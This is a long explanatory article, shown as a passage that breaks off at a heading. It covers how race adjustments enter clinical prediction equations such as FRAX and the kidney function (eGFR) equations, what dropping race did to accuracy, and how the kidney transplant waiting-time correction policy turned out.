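# When predictive accuracy hides objectionable reasoning in clinical AI

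## How a clinical equation can be accurate and still be disputed

A clinical equation turns facts about a patient, such as age, weight and blood results, into a number that a doctor can act on, like the chance of a fracture within ten years or an estimate of how well the kidneys filter. Some of these equations contain a race adjustment, which is a term or separate equation that gives patients with the same measurements different results depending on their recorded race. Race adjustment was part of the standard of care in American medicine for decades, according to WFAE's public radio report *Race-adjusted medical test scores harm Black patients* (2026). Since about 2020 many doctors have turned against it, even in equations that predicted well. The same worry applies to AI models, which can pick up race from their data even if no one writes a race term.

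FRAX, a fracture risk calculator, gives different estimates for two American women of the same age, weight, bone density and medical history if one is recorded as white and the other as Black. If the US version puts the white woman's ten-year risk of a major fracture at 20%, it puts the Black woman's at about 9%, because it multiplies the risk by 0.43 for Black women. The factor is 0.50 for Asian women and 0.53 for Hispanic women. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones reported these factors in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020) and warned that the lower estimate may delay treatment for osteoporosis.

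The lower number may be accurate. If Black women in the data behind the calculator broke fewer bones than other women with identical measurements, then 9% is the better forecast on average, and any remaining objection must be to something other than its accuracy.

### Fitting an equation and measuring its errors

Developers start with patient records that include both the inputs and the outcome. They usually fit a regression, which weights the inputs so that its results come as close as possible to the known outcomes across the whole data set. Developers tend to keep inputs that correlate with the outcome, which Vyas and colleagues grant is "a defensible empirical logic". Minority patients in the United States routinely have different health outcomes from white patients, so race often correlates with the outcome too, and developers keep it without having to explain the correlation.

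How accurate an equation is depends on the measure used. Some equations estimate a quantity that a laboratory could measure directly, but with more effort. For these, statistical bias is the typical amount by which the estimate is too high or too low in a group, and differential bias is the difference in statistical bias between two groups. P30 is the share of estimates that fall within 30% of the measured value. An equation can have no statistical bias but a low P30 if its errors are large and cancel out.

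Other equations predict the risk of an event. Calibration is the agreement between the predicted risk and the rate at which the event occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the event. The C statistic, also called the AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because the C statistic depends only on the order of the patients, halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, even though a well-calibrated model would then underestimate risk by half.

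The decision threshold is the value at which a score changes what happens to the patient, such as whether they get a referral or a place on a waiting list. Even a small error near the threshold can prevent a referral, while an error far from it may do no harm.

These measures can look good overall and hide unequal errors. In an invented example, an equation estimates how well an organ works, and doctors refer anyone who scores below 60 to a specialist. The developers test the equation on 1,000 patients.

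| | Patients | Average error | P30 | Typical estimate when the measured value is 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 1 point too low | 90% | 54: referral |
| Group B | 100 | 9 points too high | 70% | 64: no referral |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 88% | |

A developer who read only the bottom row would see no average error and a respectable P30. Group B makes up a tenth of the sample, so its errors barely affect the totals. Yet two equally sick patients, one from each group, fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Overall calibration can hide the same kind of difference between groups. If a model gives all 1,000 patients a 10% risk and 100 of them have the event, it is perfectly calibrated overall, even if the event occurred in 81 of the 900 people in group A (9%) and 19 of the 100 in group B (19%).

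The developer can easily fix this by adding 1 point to every estimate in group A and subtracting 9 from every estimate in group B, which brings the average error in both groups to zero. If A and B are races, the equation now has a race adjustment, and in this example it helps the minority, whose sick patients now get their referrals. That is the statistical case for race adjustment, and it is a serious one. But the fix doesn't explain the gap, and because it moves everyone in group B by the same amount, a patient there whose estimate was already right now gets one that is 9 points too low.

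### Race, ancestry and why race predicts at all

Race is a social category. People sort one another by appearance, descent and custom, in ways that change with time and place. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Examining the History, Consequences, and Effects of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* (2023), the emergency physician Jennifer Tsai pointed out that the US census has changed its racial categories at every count since 1790. American clinicians mostly use the federal government's list of five races and two ethnicities.

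Genetic ancestry, the descent that DNA can trace, differs from race. It varies gradually and overlaps between populations, and geneticists find more variation within racial groups than between them. Some diseases are more common among people of certain ancestries, but ancestry correlates poorly with the usual racial labels, according to *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF. The American Academy of Family Physicians gives the example of Glenda Roberts, a patient representative on a national kidney task force. She identifies as Black, and a DNA analysis put her African ancestry at 48%. She observed that she would have got onto the transplant list sooner if she had been classified as white.

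The race in a patient's record may not match the race the patient would give. Tsai cited studies in which physicians misclassified the race of more than half their patients. Often race isn't recorded at all. The review *Recommendations to improve race identification in health records* includes a study of Canadian family doctors that found race in only 1.4% of records.

Even a rough category like race can predict health, mostly because people treat one another according to it. Dorothy Roberts, a professor of law and sociology, told the same workshop that race is a political category with "staggering biological consequences", which come from social inequality. Black Americans are more likely to live near highways and toxic waste, and less likely to have health insurance. Vyas and colleagues add the physical effects of chronic stress. Because race tracks all of these conditions, however loosely,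 it correlates with illness and death.

Race is then a proxy feature, meaning an input or learned signal that predicts an outcome because it stands in for something else, as a postcode can stand in for poverty. Researchers can sometimes measure the underlying factor directly. The Kidney Donor Risk Index, which predicts whether a transplanted kidney will fail, gives kidneys from Black donors a worse score, and some transplant researchers have proposed replacing the donor's race with a test for variants of a single gene, APOL1. When nobody knows what race stands in for, researchers can't replace it this way or tell whether the correlation will hold in another hospital or in ten years.

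### Three ways race can enter a model

Race most visibly enters a clinical equation as an input, as with the 0.43 in FRAX. A race-neutral equation is one that does not take race as an input, whether or not its errors are equal across groups. Removing the input still leaves two other ways for race to affect the equation.

A model can infer race, or something close to it, from its other inputs. In *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) name insurance status and patterns of other illnesses as possible proxies for race. The clearest precedent is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It does not take race as an input, but Vyas and colleagues point out that many of its inputs vary with race and that Black defendants receive higher scores.

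Race can also influence a model's predictions through the target, the quantity the model learns to predict, or through the records it learns from. If hospitals have spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, a model that predicts spending will rate the Black patients as healthier. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, the records will understate how common it is in that group, and so will a model fitted to them. The model can match those records perfectly and still be wrong, because developers are testing it against data that contain the same error.

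These possibilities differ in how easily an outsider can find the route by which a fact about the patient changes a model's output. A published equation shows at least its direct route, so anyone can read the race term, see its size and ask the developers to defend it. A neural network has a great many numerical weights, none of them labelled "race", so researchers have to test for the route by experiment. For example, they might change the patient's stated race, hold the rest of the case fixed and see whether the output changes. *Bias in medical AI* argues that precision about causes matters even more for AI methods that are hard to interpret and that put predictive performance ahead of understanding the mechanism.

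### What can be objectionable about the reasoning

Critics of race adjustment make several different complaints, and a given equation may be open to one of them and not the others.

One objection is that the equation rests on a false claim about biology. Vyas and colleagues write that most race corrections are based, at least implicitly, on the assumption that genetic difference tracks race reliably. They concede that if it did, there might be a case for "different coefficients for different bodies", but they think such situations are exceedingly unlikely. Tsai described how the National Football League decided which retired players deserved compensation for brain injury using algorithms built on the assumption that Black players had started with lower cognitive function. The algorithms therefore assigned different degrees of injury to a Black and a white player with identical test scores,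 and the Black player was less likely to be paid.

Some clinical scores include race without a biological explanation. The STONE score, which predicts kidney stones in patients with pain in the side, gives 3 of its 13 points for not being Black. Its developers suggested no reason why Black patients should have fewer stones, and when other researchers tried the score on new patients, race did not predict stones. Better data settles a case like this, but cases in which race continues to predict the outcome are harder.

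Another complaint is that race adjustment treats a person as a group average. FRAX offers no estimate for Native American or multiracial women. One birth calculator lowers its forecast for Black patients and separately for Hispanic patients. Vyas and colleagues ask how a doctor should use it for a patient from the Dominican Republic who identifies as both, a case the guidelines did not address.

Every prediction treats people as averages. A woman of 70, for example, is given the fracture risk of women of 70. Objecting to race adjustment on this ground alone would therefore also rule out adjusting for age. Race differs from age partly because a person's recorded race can depend on who fills in the form, while nobody disputes a birth date. Age also has an understood connection to brittle bones. Most of the case against using race seems to rest on these differences, but a race-adjusted estimate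 could still be closer to the truth for most members of a group.

Even an accurate equation can be criticized for carrying past unequal care into new decisions. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons publishes a calculator for the risks of heart surgery. For a low-risk white patient having a simple bypass, it put the risk of death at 0.492%. Changing the patient's race to Black raised this to 0.586%, nearly a fifth higher. The society defended including race by saying that it is empirically associated with outcomes, but conceded that "we do not know the underlying mechanism".

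A surgeon could fairly reply that a Black patient deserves to know the real odds. But if the extra deaths come from worse care before and after the operation, using even an accurate forecast to steer Black patients away from surgery would add a new disadvantage to the old one. The remedy would be better care, which can't be inferred from the score. Vyas and colleagues make a similar distinction. They want to keep race in descriptive statistics, where it reveals inequities, but distrust its use in tools that guide doctors' decisions.

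Horsfall and colleagues make a related distinction based on the tool's purpose. When a score helps a patient and doctor decide together, for instance about a prostate biopsy, the main danger is unequal accuracy between groups. Scores used to allocate something scarce, such as donor organs, may not produce a fair distribution even if they are highly accurate.

*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* argues that including race can do good when the purpose is to account for racism and living conditions. One of its examples does this without a race term. In 2014 the US kidney allocation system began counting a patient's waiting time from the first regular dialysis if that came before listing. The change was meant to help minority patients, who had often spent longer on dialysis before being listed, and the gap between Black and white listing rates then narrowed.

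### The 2020 catalogue and what has changed since

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones published their article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 2020, as the murder of George Floyd was pushing American institutions to examine their own practices. It listed 13 race-adjusted tools in eight specialties and called the list partial. Besides FRAX, the STONE score and the surgery calculator, it took in a heart failure score, the standard equations for kidney and lung function, a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean, and these:

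| Tool | Effect of recorded race | What Vyas and colleagues feared |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney Donor Risk Index | Counts a Black donor as a bigger risk than a donor with diabetes or high blood pressure | Fewer kidneys from Black donors, and longer waits for Black patients |
| Urinary infection calculator for children under two | Gives roughly 2.5 times the risk to children not described as Black | Fewer urine tests for Black children |
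| Osteoporosis SCORE | Adds 5 points, of a possible 50, for patients who are not Black | Fewer bone scans for Black women |
| Two breast cancer risk calculators | Give lower risks to most or all groups of nonwhite women | Less screening and surveillance |
| Rectal cancer survival calculator | Predicts shorter survival for Black patients | A change, in either direction, in the treatment on offer |

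Some of the adjustments make Black patients look sicker and others make them look healthier, and the article finds cause for concern in both. Both concerns can be reasonable because a high risk score can help a patient get a scan or a drug, but it can also keep a patient from getting an operation. The heart failure score, which doctors are supposed to use in deciding on referrals to cardiology, adds 3 points for any patient who is not Black. Black patients therefore appear less likely to die, and might be referred less often as a result. The American Heart Association gave no rationale for the points. A 2019 study at a Boston hospital had already found that Black and Latino patients with heart failure were less likely than white patients to reach the cardiology ward.

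Even so, the study did not show that the score caused the gap, and the article describes most of the harms as possibilities. It argues from how the tools work and includes few measurements of what happened to patients. It proposes that doctors ask whether robust evidence supports a race correction, whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies it, and whether using it would relieve or worsen health inequities. An equation with excellent accuracy can have robust evidence behind it and still lack a plausible mechanism or worsen inequities.

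KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. In *From Recommendation to Reality*, Vyas and Levy (2026) count at least eight algorithms revised without race adjustment since 2020. Their count is not limited to the original 13, because one of the new tools they mention, the PREVENT calculator for heart disease, has no counterpart on the 2020 list. A revised equation also has to reach the clinic. A Digital Medicine Society brief, summarised by the Californian health foundation CHCF, found that a "long tail" of lesser-known race-based tools remains in California's record systems, vendor software and laboratory reference ranges, and that nobody keeps a consistent inventory of them.

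## Kidney function: the equation that multiplied by race

Almost every American laboratory that measures blood creatinine, a waste product of muscle, also reports an estimate of the patient's kidney function. Until 2021, the reports typically gave two estimates, a higher one for African American patients and a lower one for everyone else. The equations used to calculate them were on the 2020 list of race-adjusted tools. Researchers have since measured how accurate the estimates are with and without race, and what happened to transplant patients after the race term was removed.

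### What the equations estimate

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute. Doctors give it in millilitres per minute, scaled to a body surface area of 1.73 square metres, and all the GFR figures below use that unit. A healthy adult under 60 years old has a GFR above 90. A GFR that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, and international guidelines advise referral to a kidney specialist below 30. At 20 or below, an American patient on the transplant list starts to build up waiting time, which largely decides who is offered the next kidney. Waiting time also starts when a patient goes on dialysis, but by then their kidneys have failed.

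Doctors can measure GFR directly by injecting a substance such as iohexol and timing how fast the kidneys clear it from the blood. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) describes this as laborious, costly and often impractical, so doctors usually estimate GFR from creatinine instead. Muscles release creatinine steadily and the kidneys filter it out, so it builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. But the level also depends on how much creatinine the body makes. Someone who is muscular or has just eaten a steak can have high creatinine and healthy kidneys. The antibiotic trimethoprim also raises creatinine without changing GFR.

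Developers therefore have to allow for how much creatinine a patient is likely to make, mostly by using age and sex. In 1999, race was added in an equation based on data from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, a trial designed to test whether eating less protein and controlling blood pressure slowed kidney disease. The investigators had measured GFR in 1,628 patients, and they used data from 1,070 of them to fit the equation and from the other 558 to check it. Black patients had higher creatinine than white patients of the same age, sex and measured GFR, so the equation multiplied its GFR estimate for Black patients by 1.212. A national health survey had already found higher creatinine in Black adults, but it had not measured their GFR.

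To explain the difference, the investigators cited earlier studies in which Black people had more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues regard those studies as poor evidence because they relied on convenience samples and unvalidated methods of measuring muscle. They also object that trial staff assigned race by skin colour and that the analysis counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 others as white.

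### One patient, three estimates

In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a successor, fitted to 8,254 people from ten studies, of whom 2,601 were Black. Many laboratories went on using the MDRD equation, but the new one was more accurate, especially in people with healthier kidneys. Its race factor was 1.159:

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

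The "e" stands for "estimated", and Scr is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre. κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women. The min and max terms take the smaller and the larger of the two values in their brackets. The min term affects the result only if creatinine is below κ, and the max term only if it is above.

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, dividing the creatinine by 0.9 gives 3.889, so the min term is 1 and the max term is 3.889 to the power −1.209, or 0.1936. The age term is 0.9929 to the power 55, or 0.6758. Multiplying 141 by these two numbers gives 18.4. If he is recorded as Black, the last factor raises this to 21.4, and he can't yet start building up waiting time.

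In 2021 the CKD-EPI group refitted the equation to the same patients without a race term:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Here α is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. The same man now gets 19.8 whatever his race.

| Man of 55 | 2009, recorded as Black | 2009, not recorded as Black | 2021, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated GFR if creatinine is 3.5 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 19.8 |
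| Creatinine at which the estimate falls to 20 | 3.70 | 3.27 | 3.47 |

Under the 2021 equation, Black patients qualify at a lower creatinine level than before, but everyone else needs a higher one. A 55-year-old white man with a creatinine of 3.4 would have had an estimate of 19.1 under the 2009 equation and started to build up waiting time. His estimate under the 2021 equation is 20.5, so he can't start until his kidney function gets worse.

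### What removing race did to accuracy

Hospitals could take race out of the equation in two obvious ways. They could drop the 1.159, as some did, and give Black patients the estimate for non-Black patients, or they could use the equation refitted without race in 2021. The CKD-EPI group compared both with the original in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from 12 studies that it had not used to fit the equations. All 4,050 had a measured GFR. The group also tested equations that use cystatin C, a small protein that the kidneys filter out of the blood. Its level depends less on muscle and diet than creatinine's does.

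| Equation | Statistical bias, Black participants | Statistical bias, non-Black participants | Differential bias | P30, Black / non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| 2009 creatinine, factor dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 | 86.4% / 89.5% |
| 2021 creatinine, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 | 87.2% / 86.5% |
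| Cystatin C alone, without race | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 | 84.6% / 88.9% |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C, without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 | 90.5% / 90.8% |

The refitted creatinine equation was about as far off for Black participants as the old one, but in the opposite direction, and it was clearly worse for everyone else. Differential bias more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.6, and reversed direction. The new equation makes Black participants look sicker than non-Black participants with the same measured GFR, whereas the old one made them look healthier.

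Refitting the equation without race produced the same differential bias as dropping the race factor. Any creatinine equation without race gives the same estimate to two people of the same age, sex and creatinine, but in these data Black participants had a higher measured GFR on average than non-Black participants who matched on all three. Refitting can therefore only shift the error between the groups. The CKD-EPI group confirmed this by varying the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0% to 100%, which changed the size of the error in each group but not the gap between them.

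The new equation has the smaller gap between the two groups in P30, the percentage of estimates within 30% of measured kidney function. P30 was 4.4 percentage points lower for Black participants under the old equation, and the groups are less than a point apart under the new one. Because the old equation had the smaller gap in typical error, calling either equation fairer requires choosing between these measures.

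The comparison has two limitations. When the CKD-EPI group allowed for differences in how researchers measure GFR, the 2009 equation was unbiased for Black participants and underestimated GFR for everyone else. The gap between Black and other participants stayed at 3.2, so the data are better evidence of that gap than of whose estimates were right. The participants were also mostly healthy. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30, so the study is weak evidence about patients near the transplant threshold of 20.

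### Muscle, ancestry and a second blood test

If race stood in for muscle mass, measuring muscle mass should have made race unnecessary. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (Hsu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease, who were closer to the patients for whom the thresholds matter. The data included each participant's stated race, genetic markers of ancestry, blood levels of creatinine and cystatin C, and the amount of creatinine passed in urine over 24 hours.

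Without race, the creatinine equation underestimated Black participants' filtration rate by 3.99 ml/min/1.73 m², and 31% of its estimates fell within 10% of the measured value. With race, the error was 1.11 and the share was 42%. Using genetic ancestry instead of race gave similar results, with an error of 1.33 and the same 42%. Hsu and colleagues then tried to replace race and ancestry with measures of body composition and urinary creatinine. These measures differed by race, but adding them to the equation did not remove the error.

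An equation that used cystatin C, without race or ancestry, underestimated Black participants' filtration rate by 0.33 ml/min/1.73 m², and 41% of its estimates were within 10% of the measured value. It was as accurate as the race-adjusted creatinine equation, and using it doesn't require knowing why creatinine levels differ by race.

The muscle explanation may still be partly right. Its most forceful defence is *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023). Williams argues that critics who call the explanation disproven rely on an earlier study that estimated muscle from the body's electrical resistance, an inaccurate method. A French team measured the cross-section of the back muscles on CT scans and found that muscle size accounted for almost all of the difference in creatinine between Black and white patients, though the samples were modest. Williams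 also points out that the race factor never depended on the muscle theory, because its developers derived it from measured GFRs and looked for an explanation afterwards.

The race factor doesn't depend on the muscle theory, but if that theory is wrong, the factor corrects for something unknown. If the French result holds up, race was a proxy for muscle, and a poor one for a thin Black patient or a muscular white one. Doctors can't order a CT scan to measure muscle with every blood test, but cystatin C needs only a second test on the same sample.

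Later evidence on cystatin C is mostly encouraging. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, pooled 12 studies with 44,721 participants; six of the studies compared Black and non-Black people. Equations using cystatin C alone were on average 0.5 too high for Black participants and 0.1 too low for others. The creatinine equations varied far more, from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low for Black participants, depending on the equation and the people studied. Any single figure for the bias of a race-adjusted equation, including the 3.7 in the CKD-EPI comparison, therefore depends a good deal on who was in the sample.

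Cystatin C alone isn't more accurate overall than creatinine by P30. It removes most of the difference between the groups but leaves large errors in individuals. Combining the two markers gives the highest P30, above 90% for both groups.

### The arguments for removal and for retention

Supporters of removing race had reasons that did not depend on which equation was more accurate. Black Americans develop kidney failure at about three times the rate of white Americans, and they reach a transplant list less often. An equation that adds 16% to their estimated GFR can only delay when they cross a threshold for care. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that their estimates fell below 20 sooner when the calculation left out race.

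That was bound to happen, since leaving out the factor lowers every estimate by about 14%. Whether the delay was a mistake depends on which estimate was closer to the patient's real GFR. News reports often treat this as settled. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the old test made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. The overestimate of 3.7 in the CKD-EPI comparison gives that some support, but the results of Hsu and colleagues don't, because in their participants the race-adjusted estimate was nearly right and the unadjusted one was too low.

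It is also hard to say how much of the gap in care came from the equation. Delgado, Baweja and colleagues wrote in *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (2021) that nobody had conclusively attributed the disparities to race correction. Before laboratories widely reported estimated GFR, Black patients were already more likely to reach a specialist late.

Williams builds the case for retention on a principle that is easy to lose in this debate. Doctors treat kidney function, and creatinine is only a sign of it. If two people have the same creatinine but different real GFRs, the same number for both is wrong for at least one of them. He collected 50 articles that argued for abolishing race adjustment and answered their main objections in turn:

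- To the objection that race is a social category, he replies that a predictor doesn't have to be biological to improve a prediction.
- To the objection that records get race wrong, he cites the US transplant registry, where the race providers recorded matched the patient's own account for 98.6% of Black patients. This is far better than the misclassification Tsai described to the National Academies, and the kidney equations need only the distinction between Black and non-Black.
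- To the objection that race is a crude stand-in for ancestry, he replies that creatinine rises by about 1% for every 10% more African ancestry among African Americans, and that a crude stand-in would make the race factor too small, if anything.

His own proposal is separate equations for Black and non-Black patients, which he expects to give the least biased estimates for both.

Evidence such as the Hsu study mostly supports him on average error in American patients when the equation uses only creatinine. His argument is weaker when cystatin C is available, because this second blood test removes most of the difference without recording the patient's race.

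### The task force's choice

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced a joint task force to settle the question, although neither society can compel a laboratory to change its equation. The task force's 14 members included patients, pharmacists, laboratory specialists and kidney doctors, and four had co-written the CKD-EPI comparison. The task force heard testimony for months and listed 26 approaches, some with race and some without.

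The task force judged the approaches on six criteria:

1. whether laboratories could already run the test, and to a common standard
2. how easily the health system could adopt it
3. how diverse the people behind the equation were
4. how well the equation matched measured GFR
5. what it would mean for patient care, for tracking the disease in the population and for research
6. whether it put patients at the centre

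Accuracy was one of six criteria. The third alone ruled out many approaches. Titus reported in the pathologists' magazine *CAP Today* that seven of the 12 approaches without race were developed from data that included no Black people. Five approaches reached the final round.

In September 2021 the task force recommended that every American laboratory immediately adopt the refitted creatinine equation. It also called for much wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm the result in people with or at risk of kidney disease. The order of these recommendations follows from the first two criteria. The equation came first because every laboratory could quickly change a formula, but many weren't set up to run cystatin C, even though it gave smaller differences between groups.

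The task force defended the equation as having acceptable accuracy and consequences that "do not disproportionately affect any one group". That claim is hard to reconcile with a differential bias of 7.6, unless it means that the errors in the two groups are similar in size. They are, at 3.6 and 3.9, but they run in opposite directions, so they add together when a doctor compares a patient from each group against the same threshold.

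### Why European groups went another way

The figures in the CKD-EPI comparison may explain why European groups did not copy the American solution. Black patients are a small minority in most European countries. Dropping the race factor from the 2009 equation leaves the estimates for all other patients unchanged, with a typical error of 0.5. Switching to the 2021 equation would have given this large majority estimates that are typically 3.9 too high.

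The factor had also never worked well outside the United States. Mohottige and colleagues cite two groups of people of African descent living in Europe in whom it substantially overestimated kidney function, and similar failures in South Africa and Ghana. They think this refutes the idea that Black people share a common trait that the factor corrects for. Williams accepts the findings but attributes them to differences in build. In one comparison, Black Americans averaged 58.6 kg of lean tissue, Ghanaians 47.5 kg and Black South Africans 46.8 kg. If he is right, the factor described Black Americans of a certain period rather than Black people in general, which gives French and British doctors a reason not to use it.

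The European Kidney Function Consortium built its own equation on the premise that different populations need different formulas. This avoids using an American average, but someone still has to decide which population a patient belongs to.

### Giving back lost waiting time

A new equation helps only patients who have not yet reached a threshold. Black candidates already on the transplant list had lost waiting time under the old equation, and some sued. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based estimates of kidney function from July 2022. In January 2023 it ordered hospitals to correct for the waiting time these candidates had lost.

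Under the correction described in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022), a hospital searches a Black candidate's old records for a blood test that gave an estimate above 20 with the race multiplier and 20 or less without it. A candidate whose estimate was 22 with the multiplier and 19 without it, for example, would qualify. Once the hospital submits the evidence, the candidate's waiting time starts from the date of that test, even if it was years before they joined the list.

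The committees behind the policy first planned to make it voluntary because they expected large hospitals to object to the work. Public comments strongly favored a requirement, so the committees made it compulsory and gave hospitals a year to finish. Some members wanted to exclude candidates who had qualified through dialysis, since patients of any race can be referred late and white patients would get no credit for it. Others replied that the race factor could have caused the late referral. The final policy includes these candidates, but a candidate still needs the old blood test as proof.

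The committees accepted less oversight than some members wanted. Hospitals had to attest that they had reviewed their lists, but they didn't have to submit the names of everyone they had found eligible or ineligible. Collecting those names would have required another round of public comment and delayed the policy.

### What the corrections achieved

The largest evaluation, by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 181,314 adult candidates, 31% of them Black, and transplants from January 2022 to June 2025. By the end of the study, 21,119 candidates had received corrections, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) gives the median gain as 1.7 years, with half of the corrected candidates gaining between 0.9 and 3.0 years and one gaining 21.2.

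The researchers used an interrupted time series. They fitted one trend to transplant rates before the policy and another to rates after it, then measured the jump between them. The rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0) and did not change significantly among all other candidates (−1.8 to 0.7).

Ebony Boulware, who co-wrote the 2023 review of kidney equations, wrote in a commentary that the findings suggest the policy did not harm people of other races. That claim needs checking because a donated kidney can go to only one candidate. If every additional transplant for a Black candidate had replaced one for someone else, the rate among other candidates should have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000, since they outnumber Black candidates by a little over two to one. A fall that large lies outside the interval, so complete replacement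 looks unlikely, but partial replacement would fit the data. The total number of transplants was rising in these years, which may have kept other candidates from noticing a loss.

The design has other weaknesses. The policy wasn't randomly assigned, and the ban on race-based estimates took effect in the middle of the "before" period, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. After the jump, the rate among Black candidates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* quotes Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund, who thinks the gains have flattened because the policy has now made up for the past harm. But the rate fell equally fast among other candidates, which suggests a shared cause.

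Other analyses show a change in the same direction. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared the 14 months before and after the policy, adjusting for differences between candidates such as age, insurance and time on dialysis. Transplants from deceased donors became more frequent for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list declined in both groups, with no apparent difference between them.

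The OPTN's own monitoring is less clear-cut. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after. The Black share of kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%, and the share of Black candidates who joined the list before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. A Black candidate's chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. For Asian candidates, whom the old factor never penalised, it rose similarly, from 18.0% to 21.3%. At least part of the improvement for Black candidates may therefore have come from changes that also helped other candidates.

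*A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients* (Glasgow, 2026) reports the transplant researcher Jesse Schold's finding that only 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, and that the share varied between hospitals. Some patients had no early kidney disease on record because they learned of it only when their kidneys failed. Others had been tested, but in another health system or too long ago for the hospital to find the result. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that, of 274 Black patients eligible for review at one hospital, 109 received corrections and 104 lacked the laboratory records needed for one. Schold suspects that patients with better access to care had more old tests to show. If so, patients who had received the least care were the least likely to receive a correction.

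### Patients who now look healthier

The transplant studies follow people with late-stage kidney disease, but the 2021 equation changes many more diagnoses of early disease, near the threshold of an estimated GFR of 60. A 55-year-old white man with a creatinine of 1.35 had an estimated GFR of 58 under the 2009 equation and has one of 62 under the new one. Unless he has another sign of kidney damage, such as protein in his urine, he no longer meets the definition of chronic kidney disease.

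Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose the diagnosis in this way and another 4.59 million would move to a milder stage, while 434,000 Black adults would gain a diagnosis and 584,000 would move to a more severe stage. The CKD-EPI group's own projection was smaller overall but showed changes in the same directions, with about 3.2 million fewer non-Black adults and 0.6 million more Black adults counted as having the disease.

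These figures count changed labels, which can help or hurt patients. A Black patient whose estimate drops may see a specialist earlier, but may also lose access to a drug that doctors avoid when GFR is low, or be turned down as a kidney donor. A white patient whose estimate rises may be spared needless worry, or may get a drug at a dose too high for his kidneys. Williams argues that later rates of kidney failure and death don't support the claim that the new equation uncovers hidden disease in Black patients. Comparable evidence on the millions reclassified because their estimates rose would require years of follow-up, since most people with a GFR near 60 are far from kidney failure. Delgado and colleagues warned before the change that conclusive studies of outcomes would probably take that long.

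## Lung function: what counts as normal

A doctor who doubts a kidney equation can compare its estimate with a measured filtration rate. A lung equation can't be checked this way, because the machine has already measured the patient's lungs and the equation supplies the standard for judging the result. Until 2023, the standard that American specialists recommended depended on the patient's race.

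In a spirometry test, the patient breathes in as deeply as possible, then blows out hard into a tube until no more air comes. The forced vital capacity (FVC) is the total volume of that breath, and the FEV1 is the part that leaves in the first second. If the FEV1 is an unusually small share of the FVC, something is probably obstructing the airways, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). If both volumes are low but their ratio is normal, the lungs may be scarred or the breathing muscles weak, and doctors often order more tests.

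A reading of 2.26 litres means little on its own, since a tall man of 25 should manage far more than a short woman of 80. Laboratories therefore use a reference equation, fitted to data from healthy non-smokers, to predict a normal reading for someone of the patient's age, sex and height. They report the patient's reading as a percentage of this prediction and as a z-score, the number of standard deviations the reading is above or below the prediction. By convention, a z-score below about −1.64 counts as abnormal, although 5% of healthy people also fall below that line.

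### One breath and three expected values

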